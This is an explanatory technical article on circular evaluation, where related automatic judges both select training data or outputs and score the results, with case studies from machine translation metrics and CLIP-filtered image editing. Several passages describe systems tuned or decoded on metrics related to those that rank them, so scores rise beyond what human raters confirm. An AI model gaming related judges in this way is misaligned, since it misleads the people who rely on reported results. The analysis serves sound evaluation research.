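# Circular evaluation when the judge that selects data and the judge that reports results are related

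## How a selection judge and a reporting judge come to be related

In machine learning, circular evaluation means measuring a system with an automatic scorer that also helped to build it, or with a closely related one. Automatic scorers now do much of the work that human raters once did. They grade training examples, pick the best of several outputs, supply the reward in reinforcement learning and produce the numbers that papers report. When related scorers do two of these jobs, a mistake they share can shape the system at one stage and then count as an improvement at the next. The published gain is then partly real and partly shared error, and readers can't tell from the number alone how much of it is error.

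Suppose a developer has 50,000 question-answer pairs. A language model grades them all, and the developer trains a smaller model on the 5,000 with the highest grades. To test whether the filtering helped, the developer trains a second copy of the smaller model on 5,000 random pairs and gives both copies a few hundred new questions. Another language model, from the same company as the grader, chooses the better answer to each question. It chooses the answer from the model trained on filtered pairs 60% of the time. Some of that margin probably reflects better answers, but some could come from a preference that the company's two models share. If both favour bulleted lists and confident openings, the grader will have kept examples with those features, the smaller model will have learnt them, and the second judge will have rewarded them.

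The grader in this pipeline is the *selection judge*, and the model whose verdicts the developer publishes is the *reporting judge*. The *reported gain* is the improvement over the baseline according to the reporting judge. Checking that gain requires an *independent reference*, a measurement that had no part in the selection and has no known tie to the selection judge, such as blind human ratings or questions with an answer key. *Inflation* is the part of the reported gain that the independent reference does not confirm.

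### The scorers

An LLM judge is a large language model that developers prompt or train to score or compare outputs. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists three forms: pointwise (one output at a time), pairwise (two at once) and listwise (a whole set). In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a pointwise verdict is a number from 1 to 10, and a pairwise verdict is "A", "B" or a tie. The most common headline number is the win rate, which comes from pairwise comparison and is the share of prompts on which the judge picks the system's answer over a fixed opponent's. Ties usually count as half a win, so 50% means the two are even. The order of the two answers can change the judge's verdict, so careful evaluators run both orders. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found that their four judges named a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the answers were swapped.

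LLM judges were already choosing training data in 2023, when *AlpaGasus* used ChatGPT to rate each training example from 0 to 5 and trained LLaMA models on the examples above a threshold. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (Han and Huang, 2026) used a pipeline much like the invented one above. It compared five filters that each kept at most a tenth of an instruction dataset. GPT-4.1-mini then compared the answers of the model trained on each filtered set with those of a model trained on the full dataset. The paper's "winning score" is 1 + (wins − losses) / prompts. Every filter scored above 1.0, which means its model won more comparisons than it lost.

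Han and Huang also ran benchmarks with answer keys, and the results were mixed. With Llama 3.1 8B and the WizardLM dataset, the judge preferred all five filtered models to the full-data model (1.11 to 1.19), and all five also beat it on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. But all five did worse on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, scoring 50 to 53% against 55%. This shows why a judge's verdict alone is weak evidence that a model improved, though it doesn't measure inflation in the judge's scores, because open-ended chat and arithmetic are different skills.

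For images the usual scorer is CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the web. One half of CLIP turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other half does the same for a text. Training pushed the vectors of matching pairs together and those of mismatched pairs apart. The CLIP score of an image and a caption is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which measures how closely the two point in the same direction. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a metric for captions, 2.5 × max(cosine, 0). Raw cosines generally fell between 0 and about 0.4, so the factor of 2.5 stretches them over the range from 0 to 1.

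CLIP also selects data. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) describes a standard baseline that keeps the 30% of web image-caption pairs with the highest CLIP similarity and trains a new network on them. Most filters in this line of work keep only the top 15 to 20%, according to the survey in *Filter Like You Test* (2025). So the same network can select an image generator's training pictures and later score the generator's output.

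### Kinds of lineage

*Lineage* is what two judges share because of their origin. The closest tie is identity, where one model does both jobs. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adds two looser ties between language models. One is inheritance, where developers fine-tune one model from the other or train it on the other's outputs. The other is family, where the models are different versions or sizes from one developer, with a common design and largely overlapping training data. The paper studies a model that writes training data for a student model and a related model that judges the student, but the categories apply just as well when the first model only selects the data.

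Two judges can also have a *shared backbone*, which means that their developers started from the same pretrained network and trained it further for different purposes. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports that biases from the backbone persist after further training in reward models, which are networks fine-tuned to predict which answer people will prefer. The paper compares ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. It also recounts an earlier test in which reward models scored every possible one-word answer to the question of what is the greatest thing ever. A Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Love", while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, favored variants of "Freedom". Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the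 pretrained networks and reproduced it in their own reward models, using identical data and settings on each backbone.

Common training data is the weakest connection between two judges and the hardest to avoid, because most large models learn from much the same web data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 349 models on one leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% expected from random guessing. Sharing a developer was associated with roughly 7 more percentage points of agreement, and sharing an architecture with roughly 8. More accurate models also agreed more often in their mistakes than weaker ones did, regardless of who developed them. On another leaderboard, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the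 same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

Saying that two judges have no known shared lineage is a weaker claim than saying they are independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge from different vendors. Developers also create ties unintentionally. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), on the automatic grading of written reports, warns that a system and its evaluator may happen to run on the same underlying language model or use a similar prompt. Reuse is also convenient, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) points out that practitioners tend to use an off-the-shelf model, or an earlier version of the one they are training, as the judge.

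### Direct and indirect interference

*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025), a paper on machine translation, distinguishes two ways a judge can influence a system. Interference is *direct* when the judge picks among the outputs that the evaluation later scores. For example, a translation system might write twenty versions of a sentence and deliver the one with the highest quality score. Interference is *indirect* when the judge affects the model's weights, by filtering its training data or supplying a training signal. Pombal and colleagues expect direct interference to distort evaluation more.

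The usual precaution is to select with one metric and report with another. This works only if the two metrics agree solely because both track what humans value. Pombal and colleagues doubt that this condition holds for translation, where most metrics are built from similar data and architectures.

Two better-known problems look similar. In test-set contamination, benchmark questions or close variants of them appear in a model's training data and raise its score. New questions fix this, but they don't fix a related judge, because the same preferences affect its grades on every question. The other problem is self-preference, a judge's tendency to score its own text too highly. It can occur without a selection step, but it requires a judge to grade its own writing, and in the pipeline above neither judge wrote any of the answers being compared. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues,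 2025), a catalogue of evaluation failures in search, also lists circularity, test-set leaks and self-preference, which it calls "LLM narcissism", as separate entries.

The problems mix in practice. A judge that favors its own style will keep more text from related models when it filters a pool written by many models. The problems can also be hard to tell apart from outside. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out that two models may agree because each reasoned its way to the answer, both saw the benchmark in training, or both inherited the same habits, and that agreement alone does not show which explanation is correct.

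### A simple model of the inflation

A little algebra shows how large the inflation can get. Give every item in the pool a true quality T. The selection judge's score is

S = T + L + e

where L is error that the judge shares with its relatives and e is private error. The reporting judge's score is

R = T + L + e′

with the same L and a private error e′ of its own. Assume that all four quantities are independent and normally distributed. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, draws a similar line between bias that stays with an evaluator, part of which others may share, and noise that is new at each judgment. In his model, too, an evaluator who sits at two stages carries one bias into both.

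Now keep the items with the highest S. Their average S lies above the pool's average by i × sd(S), where sd is the standard deviation and i, the selection intensity, depends only on the fraction kept. For the top 10%, i is about 1.755. The other quantities rise in proportion to their covariance with S. The covariance of T with S is var(T), since T is the only thing they have in common. R and S have both T and L in common, so their covariance is var(T) + var(L). Dividing each covariance by var(S) and multiplying by i × sd(S) gives

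true gain = i × var(T) / sd(S)

reported gain = i × (var(T) + var(L)) / sd(S)

The unreal share of the reported gain is therefore var(L) / (var(T) + var(L)).

Animal breeders use the same reasoning to predict how much of a selected herd's advantage will show up in its calves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) covers the case without L, where a proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise. The expected true gain then shrinks by the factor var(true) / (var(true) + var(noise)).

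Suppose var(T) = 1, var(L) = 0.5 and var(e) = 0.5. Then var(S) = 2 and sd(S) is about 1.41. The figures below assume a filter that keeps the top 10% and are in standard deviations of true quality.

| Who reports the gain | Reported gain | Unreal share |
|---|---|---|
| An independent reference | 1.24 | none |
| A related judge with fresh private error | 1.86 | one third |
| The selection judge, rescoring the same items | 2.48 | one half |

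The last row is higher because selection favours a high e as well as a high L, so some items were kept partly because the judge's errors raised their scores. If the judge scores the same items again with the same errors, those errors raise the scores again. This happens in direct interference, which fits what Pombal and colleagues expected. In indirect interference, the judge scores new outputs from a newly trained model, so only its stable preferences carry over, not its errors on the old items. The middle row therefore applies even to the selection judge itself, though with a larger L than any related judge would have, because it shares all of its stable preferences with itself.

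Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, show the luck component in isolation. They let language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, keeping a rewrite whenever it scored better on a small set of questions. The questions had known answers, so no judge's taste affected the scores. The final score on the selection set exceeded accuracy on unused questions by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 questions not used in selection removed the bias on average, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. More items and fresh items both counteract e, but neither affects L.

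Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, come close to directly testing the ordering. They pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in the random seed, fine-tuned each copy into five reward models, and used individual reward models to pick the best of several outputs. The reward model that picked the winners scored them highest. Reward models from the same pretraining run scored them lower, and those from a different run lower still. Since all five runs used the same corpus, even the lowest scores probably contain some shared error.

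Under the formula, the unreal share of the reported gain does not depend on i, so a stricter filter increases the real gain and the inflation together. Keeping the top 1% (i of about 2.67) gives a true gain of 1.88 and a reported gain of 2.83. A more worrying consequence is that the related judge can favor the worse of two filters. If a rival filter has the same private error but no shared error, its score is T + e, and keeping the top 10% gives a true gain of 1.43, compared with 1.24 for the first filter. The related judge reports 1.43 for the rival and 1.86 for the first filter, so a developer who trusts it picks the worse one.

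### What the model leaves out

The most important thing the formulas omit is training. They describe the selected items, but in an indirect pipeline the reporting judge scores a model trained on those items, which may learn T and L at different rates. Suppose the model picks up 20% of the selected data's advantage in true quality but 40% of its advantage in shared error, because a format is easier to copy than good reasoning. Then half of the reported gain is unreal, instead of a third. If the model picks up only 10% of the shared error, the unreal share falls to a fifth. Li and colleagues suspect that small models in particular learn surface features such as format and little else, but the rates have to be measured and surely differ between tasks.

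The assumption that true quality and error are independent is also doubtful. Long answers are often better, and a judge may also overrate length. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), positive covariance between the goal and the error increases the error's share of a high score, so a given score indicates less real quality.

Under the simple model with normal distributions, a higher score always means higher expected quality, however extreme the score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that this can fail when errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are more common than a normal distribution would predict. If the error's tail is heavy enough compared with that of true quality, score and quality correlate negatively among the top items, and a very strict filter does harm. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*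 reports a similar failure in experiments, where the true reward did not always keep rising with the proxy. Independent normal noise cannot explain this. Reinforcement learning is probably the worst case, since it keeps generating new outputs and can drift towards whatever the judge overrates, while a filter can only choose from what is already in the pool.

### Home advantage

Measuring inflation takes an independent reference, and many published experiments have none. What they sometimes have is two filters and two judges. Let A and B each select data for a system, with everything else about the two systems the same, and let both judges score both systems. Write G_AB for the gain of the system selected by A under judge B. The *home advantage* is then

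H = ½ (G_AA + G_BB − G_AB − G_BA)

It measures how much better a system does with the judge that selected its data than with the other judge, relative to the rival system.

Crossing filters with judges cancels overall differences in filter quality and judge leniency. If filter B adds 2 points under any judge, those points enter G_BB with a plus sign and G_BA with a minus sign. If judge A is lenient and adds 3 points to every gain, those points enter G_AA with a plus sign and G_BA with a minus sign. The remainder is the effect of pairing a particular filter with a particular judge.

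Awuni and colleagues show what happens without this step. Their panel had judges from four model families comparing answers from the same four families, with no judge grading its own text. They split each average score into a judge effect, a candidate effect and an interaction between the two. The obvious statistic is how much more support a judge gives its own family than it gives the others, but this closely tracked how good the family was (a correlation of 0.95). Alibaba's Qwen was the strongest candidate and Yi the weakest, so the Qwen judge looked strongly biased, at +0.160, and the Yi judge looked unbiased, at −0.004. When Awuni and colleagues held the candidate fixed and compared judges, both families received 0.076 of extra support from their own judge.

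Han and Huang's results have the same difficulty. One of their five filters, DEITA, uses scorers that its developers distilled from proprietary language models. The reporting judge, GPT-4.1-mini, is also a proprietary language model, so it may be related to those scorers. DEITA nevertheless had the lowest winning score of the five filters in all four comparisons. GPT-4.1-mini may not have favoured DEITA, or it may have done so and DEITA is an even weaker filter than its scores suggest. The results can't distinguish these possibilities because they come from a single reporting judge.

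The formula works only if the two judges report on comparable scales. Suppose there is no favouritism and filter B is better, so that judge A reports gains of 4 for filter A's system and 6 for filter B's. Judge B measures the same gains in units half the size, so it reports 8 and 12. Then H = ½ (4 + 12 − 8 − 6) = 1, an apparent home advantage that comes entirely from the difference in units. Dividing each judge's gains by the spread of its scores on a common set of outputs largely removes the problem, as does converting all results to win rates, provided these stay well away from 0 and 100%.

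Home advantage can also be small when inflation is large. In the worked example, if the shared errors are unrelated across the two lineages, the home advantage is 0.62, equal to the inflation (1.86 minus 1.24). But if half of the variance of L is common to both lineages, each judge also rewards part of the other's error, and the home advantage drops to 0.31 while the inflation stays at 0.62. Two judges trained on the same human ratings could show almost no home advantage and still greatly overstate both systems.

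## Translation data filtered by one quality metric and scored by its relatives

Machine translation has unusually good evidence on related judges because the field has many automatic metrics and a yearly competition in which people rate the same outputs that the metrics score. Pombal and colleagues call the general problem *metric interference*. They distinguish direct from indirect interference and measured both. In one experiment they used a metric to select a model's training data, and in the other they used it to choose among finished translations.

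### The metrics and their family ties

The oldest metrics in use count overlap with a human reference translation. BLEU counts shared words and short word sequences, and chrF counts shared sequences of characters. These metrics aren't trained, so they can't inherit a bias from a network or from a set of ratings. However, they score a good translation lower if it uses different words from the reference.

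Learned metrics are neural networks trained to predict human ratings of translations. Some compare the translation with a reference. Others, called quality estimation (QE) metrics, need only the source text and the translation. QE metrics are the natural choice for filtering because they can score any sentence pair from the web.

Pombal and colleagues used five learned metrics. The translation company Unbabel and its partners built three of them on the XLM-RoBERTa line of multilingual networks: COMET, its reference-free version CometKiwi, and xCOMET, which runs with or without a reference. Google built MetricX on its mT5 network and BLEURT on a BERT-style one. Despite these different networks, all five metrics are trained mostly on ratings that people gave to past entries at WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, so none can serve as an independent check on another. In Pombal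 and colleagues' data, the scores that COMET and BLEURT gave to individual translations correlated at 0.75.

### Three filters and nine scores

For the filtering experiment, Pombal and colleagues drew 10 million sentence pairs from OPUS, a public collection of translated text. They fine-tuned four copies of Gemma-2B, a small Google language model, on 80,000 pairs each. They chose a model that wasn't specialised for translation so that differences in the data would show. One copy got a random sample, and the other three got the pairs with the best scores from CometKiwi, xCOMET-QE and MetricX-QE respectively. The three filtered sets barely overlapped, which suggests that the metrics measure different qualities in a translation.

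Each model then translated the WMT 2023 test set between English and German and between English and Chinese, and nine metrics scored the results. The table gives the gains over random selection for English to Chinese, where the effects were largest. MetricX counts errors, so a gain on that metric means a lower score.

| Reporting metric | Score with random data | Gain, CometKiwi filter | Gain, xCOMET filter | Gain, MetricX filter |
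|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | 67.79 | 5.20 | 0.75 | 4.29 |
| xCOMET-QE | 69.47 | 3.76 | 5.28 | 4.34 |
| xCOMET with reference | 70.19 | 4.16 | 5.08 | 4.66 |
| MetricX-QE | 3.93 | 1.34 | 0.63 | 1.49 |
| MetricX with reference | 3.78 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 1.12 |
| COMET | 76.78 | 2.50 | 0.73 | 1.96 |
| BLEURT | 59.71 | 3.02 | −0.66 | 2.16 |
| BLEU | 21.70 | 4.46 | 2.46 | 1.37 |
| chrF | 24.36 | 2.21 | 1.77 | −0.32 |

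The apparent benefit of the xCOMET filter depends heavily on which metric scores the results. The filter gains 5.28 points on xCOMET-QE but only 0.75 on CometKiwi, and it loses 0.66 on BLEURT. The CometKiwi filter gains on every metric, both here and in the other language pairs.

Each of the three selection metrics gave its highest score to the model trained on the data it had selected, and the reference-based versions of xCOMET and MetricX did the same. Three teams, each using a different one of these filters, could therefore all publish tables in which their own filter wins. Switching from the QE version of a metric to the reference-based version would not expose the problem.

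The home-advantage formula puts a number on this for CometKiwi and xCOMET-QE:

H = ½ (5.20 + 5.28 − 3.76 − 0.75) ≈ 3.0

That is more than half of the gain either filter shows when scored by its own metric. Differences in units probably matter little, because those two gains are almost the same size. But the table gives one score per filter and no spread across repeated training runs, so the 3.0 has no error bar. The two metrics are also related, so the inflation could be larger than the home advantage.

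MetricX has a much smaller scale, so comparing it with the other metrics requires a common unit. If each metric's gain for its own filter is set to 1, the home advantage is 0.57 between CometKiwi and xCOMET-QE, 0.38 between xCOMET-QE and MetricX-QE, and 0.14 between CometKiwi and MetricX-QE. The two Unbabel metrics differ most in how they score each other's filters, while CometKiwi and Google's MetricX nearly agree, which is not the order that lineage would predict. One table for one language pair is thin evidence, but it suggests that a shared developer and a similar backbone are a poor guide to which filters a metric will score highly.

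The filtering experiment had no human ratings, so it can't show that any of these gains is false. Most of the evidence suggests they are real. Nearly every metric scored the filtered models above the random one, and BLEU and chrF mostly agreed, although they have no learned preferences to share with the filters. The experiment doesn't settle which filter is best. Among the filtered models, CometKiwi's scored highest on COMET, BLEURT, BLEU and chrF but lowest on both versions of xCOMET. COMET is closely related to CometKiwi, so the case for that filter rests mainly on BLEURT, BLEU and chrF. Pombal and colleagues conclude only that interference makes the best filter hard to identify.

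### When the metric picks the translation

The direct case uses *minimum Bayes risk* (MBR) decoding. A translation model normally produces one output, often by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next token at every step. In MBR decoding the model instead samples N different translations of the same text. There is no human reference at this stage, so the other samples stand in for one. A metric M compares each candidate h with every sample r, and the system delivers the candidate with the highest average:

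chosen translation = the h that maximises (1/N) × Σ M(h, r)

The idea is that a translation close to many plausible alternatives is unlikely to be badly wrong. A simpler variant, QE decoding, outputs the candidate with the best reference-free score.

Pombal and colleagues sampled 20 candidates per text from Tower-v2-7B, Unbabel's translation model, and compared MBR decoding with greedy decoding. From English to Chinese, MBR with COMET raised the COMET score by 1.16 points but lowered chrF by 3.48 and BLEU by 4.25. Under a published conversion of metric points into human preferences, people would prefer a system with that COMET gain more than 90% of the time. Pombal and colleagues think this figure is probably too high under interference, because the conversion assumes that the system wasn't tuned on the metric.

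The COMET-decoded system also gained on CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX, but it lost 0.34 on BLEURT. The BLEURT-decoded system gained 1.44 on BLEURT and lost 0.16 on COMET. The home advantage between COMET and BLEURT is therefore 1.55, which is larger than either system's gain on the metric used to decode it. In the filtering experiment, by contrast, CometKiwi and xCOMET-QE each still showed some gain from the other's filter. English to Chinese is an extreme case, however, since the learned metrics all agreed in the other three directions.

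Language models used as judges behaved in much the same way. For Chinese-to-English translation, Pombal and colleagues tried Prometheus 2, an open model trained for grading, and InstructScore, which grades translations. Decoding with Prometheus 2 raised its own score from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered COMET by 0.80 and chrF by 2.81. Decoding with InstructScore also raised its own score and lowered COMET and chrF. Each judge's score also rose slightly when the other was used for decoding, so a developer who selected with one and reported with the other would have seen a small gain even though COMET and chrF fell.

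Average scores don't show where the distortion occurs. Pombal and colleagues first compared the 70-billion-parameter Tower model with the 7-billion one, both with greedy decoding, as an example of an improvement made without using a metric. COMET and chrF agreed on the direction of change for more than 70% of translations. When they compared COMET-based MBR with greedy decoding, agreement fell to about 63%, and in roughly a third of cases COMET rose while chrF did not. Decoding with BLEURT also distorted the relation between COMET and chrF, though less, which shows that interference can spread to a metric that wasn't used in the selection.

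A fall in chrF may not mean a worse translation, because MBR may select wording that differs from the reference. Pombal and colleagues note that overlap metrics may be biased against a system tuned on a learned metric, and they leave open how much of the disagreement is real. But they found the same kind of distortion between COMET and human scores in the WMT 2024 English-to-Chinese data.

### Human ratings of metric-chosen translations

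*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) reports a larger test from Google with human raters. The researchers sampled 128 translations per text from Gemini 1.0 Pro and used a range of metrics to choose among them. Raters then marked errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs. The same rater scored every version of a given passage, from 0 (no errors) to 25.

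Choosing translations with one metric also raised the scores from related metrics. Choosing with MetricX-QE, for instance, improved the average scores from MetricX, two sizes of xCOMET and three versions of CometKiwi. But the raters did not find that any of the eight metrics tested singly chose translations that were generally better than those from greedy decoding. In four combinations of metric and language, they found the chosen translations significantly worse, even though other learned metrics scored them as significantly better.

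Human ratings did not confirm most of the reported gain for these systems, and reporting with a different learned metric did not help. The study could have missed small real gains because only one person rated each translation, and it covers only one translation model. Earlier studies with human raters found that single-metric MBR decoding beat greedy decoding. Kovacs and colleagues suspect that those gains came from fluency and style, where older models had more room to improve. In their own data, the greedy translations already scored better than the professional references, and decoding with one metric tended to improve fluency but reduce accuracy.

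In one of their examples, metrics from two unrelated developers make the same mistake. A Chinese customer calls to ask whether an order has shipped, and the seller answers that it hasn't yet but can go out in the afternoon. MBR decoding with MetricX and with xCOMET-XXL chose a smooth English sentence in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. The rater penalized it 10 points for inaccuracy. Both metrics scored it above the greedy translation, which was clumsy but correct, while CometKiwi and COMET scored it below the greedy translation.

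That disagreement suggests that choosing with several metrics at once could help. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the 128 candidates under each metric and chose the one with the best average rank. Their most successful mixture included MetricX, COMET, BLEURT and several overlap metrics, and left out xCOMET and CometKiwi because of their licences. The raters scored its translations significantly better than those from greedy decoding overall, and best of all the systems in five of the six language pairs. A candidate has to score well on metrics that make different mistakes, so an error peculiar to one metric has less influence on the choice.

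Ensembles of metrics improve the translations but make them harder to evaluate automatically, because any metric used for selection can no longer be used to score the results without direct interference. Kovacs and colleagues describe the automatic evaluation of such systems as an open problem.

### Automatic and human rankings at WMT

The 2024 WMT competition shows how this affects a leaderboard. Unbabel entered a 70-billion-parameter Tower model that used MBR decoding with COMET. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model came first in the automatic ranking for all 11 language pairs, while human raters put it in the winning group for eight. The organisers blame the discrepancy on the use of COMET for both decoding and ranking. According to Pombal and colleagues, the ranking actually combined MetricX-XL and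 CometKiwi-XL, which would mean that the decoding and ranking metrics shared a family and training data but were not the same metric. Either way, the inflation was limited, since eight wins was still the best result of any participating team.

The gap was wider in 2025. The organisers had broadened their automatic ranking to xCOMET-XL, MetricX, CometKiwi and two LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A, both using a grading prompt called GEMBA. They hoped the LLM judges would reduce the bias towards systems that re-rank their outputs. But Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that some entrants had used GEMBA as a training reward.

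One of these entrants was Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning on scores from xCOMET-XXL and from GEMBA run on the DeepSeek V3 model. The automatic ranking used another size of xCOMET and the GEMBA prompt on other language models, so it was closely related to the model's reward. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model ranked first automatically in every language pair except English to Bhojpuri, where the organisers used only a variant of chrF. People rated 16 of the pairs. They tied it for first in two, Italian and Korean, and placed it between eighth and twelfth in Japanese. Much of its quality was real, since it was still the best of the smaller open models in ten pairs.

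For English-to-Czech translation, human raters gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 88.7 points out of 100 and Shy-hunyuan-MT 87.1. The two LLM judges also put Gemini ahead, by 2.1 points and 0.1 points. All three trained metrics reversed the order, with xCOMET-XL giving Shy-hunyuan-MT 0.639 and Gemini 0.574. Laniqo, which used MBR decoding and quality estimation, ranked second on xCOMET-XL, but human raters gave it 66.1, near the bottom of the 20 systems they scored.

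Some such gaps have causes other than tuning. In Egyptian Arabic, the automatic ranking put Shy-hunyuan-MT first, but raters gave it 3.2 points and GPT-4.1 77.0. The organisers explain that many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, and that QE metrics are typically not given the information about which variety was wanted. Raters scored general-purpose models such as Command R7B just as low. The ranking would therefore have been wrong even if nobody had trained on the metrics.

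The organisers also used the automatic ranking to choose which systems would get human ratings. With 36 teams and a limited budget, they sent about 18 systems per language pair to the raters. The others kept their automatic rank as the official result. A team that tuned on related metrics therefore had a better chance of being selected for human rating. For the next edition, WMT (2026) planned to have people evaluate every submission apart from obvious outliers.

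Some developers have stopped choosing translations with trained metrics. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, took eight translations of each text from the 2025 human-rated data and tested how closely various judges' rankings matched the human raters'. They measured the match with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The best trained metric, a version of CometKiwi, reached 0.05 for Chinese and 0.09 for Russian. LLM judges that compared the translations in pairs reached up to 0.23 and 0.31.

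Interference may explain part of the trained metrics' failure. Eleven teams in 2025 reported using MBR decoding and nine mentioned quality estimation. If a team has already picked the output that a metric scores highest, that metric's score adds little information about the output's quality. The task was also hard for people. On passages that all annotators rated, their scores correlated at only 0.23 for Chinese and 0.36 for Russian.

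In Wu and colleagues' own entry, Gemini-3.5-Flash and GPT-5.4 each wrote eight versions of a translation, and Gemini-3.5-Flash picked the best one. It was therefore comparing its own translations with GPT-5.4's, which adds possible self-preference to direct interference. The 2025 ranking already relied partly on LLM judges, so using LLM judges for selection may recreate the same problem.

### Correcting the score afterwards

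Pombal and colleagues also tried to repair the reported number. Their method, MintAdjust, estimates the score that the interfering metric would have given if it had not taken part in the selection. For COMET it works as follows:

1. Take translations from a system that did not use COMET, such as Tower-v2 with greedy decoding.
2. Score each of them with COMET and with several other metrics (chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX in the main test).
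3. Train a regression model, here a random forest of 1,000 shallow decision trees, to predict the COMET score from the other scores.
4. Score the outputs of the COMET-tuned system with the other metrics only, and let the regression predict what COMET should have said.

The regression's prediction replaces the real COMET score. If decoding has raised COMET without changing the other metrics, the prediction does not include that increase. The method needs no human ratings.

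The test used the WMT 2024 human ratings and every comparison between the COMET-decoded Tower system and another entrant. The measure, soft pairwise accuracy, is highest when a metric and the raters rank the same system higher with the same statistical confidence. MintAdjust scored 0.8278 and uncorrected COMET 0.8277. Against only the strongest rivals, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, they scored 0.685 and 0.678. Both margins are very small. It may matter more that MetricX, CometKiwi and xCOMET did no better than COMET, the metric that had chosen the translations, so the usual precaution of switching to another learned metric would not have helped.

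Accuracy rose to 0.866 when Pombal and colleagues trained the regression on translations from all the other entrants and used only reference-based metrics as inputs. But they compared 18 combinations of inputs and training systems on the same test data, so the best result is probably partly luck. A much simpler method, which rescales the reference-based metrics for each translation and averages them, reached 0.846 without regression.

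MintAdjust can remove only the COMET errors that its input metrics don't share. If COMET and xCOMET both overrate a fluent mistranslation, the regression predicts a high COMET score from the high xCOMET score, and the error remains. Using only overlap metrics as inputs doesn't solve this, because accuracy fell to between 0.60 and 0.65. The user also has to know which metric interfered, which an outside evaluator often can't find out. The correction was tested only on MBR decoding with COMET, so it is unknown whether it would help to choose between the three training-data filters.

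## Image data filtered with CLIP and scored with CLIP

Machine translation has several rival metrics and yearly human ratings, so outsiders can at least tell when related judges give misleading results. Image editing had fewer such checks at first. An influential early system used the same network, CLIP, to choose its training images and to score its results.

### CLIP at both ends of InstructPix2Pix

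InstructPix2Pix takes an image and a written instruction, such as "make it a grocery store", and returns an edited image. Real before-and-after pictures with matching instructions are scarce, so Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022), in *InstructPix2Pix*, generated their training data with other models:

1. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on 700 hand-written examples. Given a caption, it then wrote an edit instruction and a caption for the edited image.
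2. For each pair of captions, the image generator Stable Diffusion produced 100 pairs of images. A technique called Prompt-to-Prompt kept the two images in a pair alike, to a degree that varied at random.
3. CLIP scored every pair. Brooks and colleagues discarded a pair if the similarity between its two images was below 0.75, if the similarity between image and caption was below 0.2, or if a measure called directional similarity was below 0.2.
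4. They ranked the remaining pairs by directional similarity and kept up to four.

Directional similarity compares the change in the images with the change in the captions. Write I₁ and I₂ for the CLIP vectors of the images before and after the edit, and T₁ and T₂ for the vectors of the two captions. The measure is the cosine of the angle between the two differences:

directional similarity = (I₂ − I₁) · (T₂ − T₁) / (|I₂ − I₁| × |T₂ − T₁|)

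Suppose the captions describe a girl riding a horse and a girl riding a dragon. The difference between their vectors points roughly from "horse" to "dragon", and a pair of images scores high if their vectors differ in the same direction. The formula divides by the lengths of both differences, so the size of the change doesn't affect the score, and the filter also needs a minimum similarity between the images.

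Keeping four pairs out of 100 is stricter than the top-10% filter in the worked example. If all 100 pass the thresholds, the selection intensity is about 2.1.

Brooks and colleagues evaluated the finished editor, InstructPix2Pix, on two measures that the filter had also used, the CLIP similarity between the input and output images and directional similarity. They compared it with SDEdit, an older method that adds noise to an image and uses Stable Diffusion to redraw it from a caption. At the same directional similarity, InstructPix2Pix stayed notably closer to the input image.

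Stable Diffusion also depends on CLIP, because it takes its prompts as CLIP text vectors. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) note in *DataComp* that its training images came from LAION-2B, and LAION's creators had used CLIP to filter that collection. These connections affect both SDEdit and InstructPix2Pix, since both ran on Stable Diffusion, but only InstructPix2Pix was trained on image pairs selected with CLIP for high scores on the reported measures.

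The paper also tests training without the filter. The resulting editor preserved less of the input image, as measured by CLIP image similarity. Some of that effect is surely real, because Prompt-to-Prompt sometimes fails and produces two quite different pictures, and removing such pairs should help. But CLIP both filtered the data and scored the results, and the paper has no human ratings, so it can't show how much of the gain is inflation.

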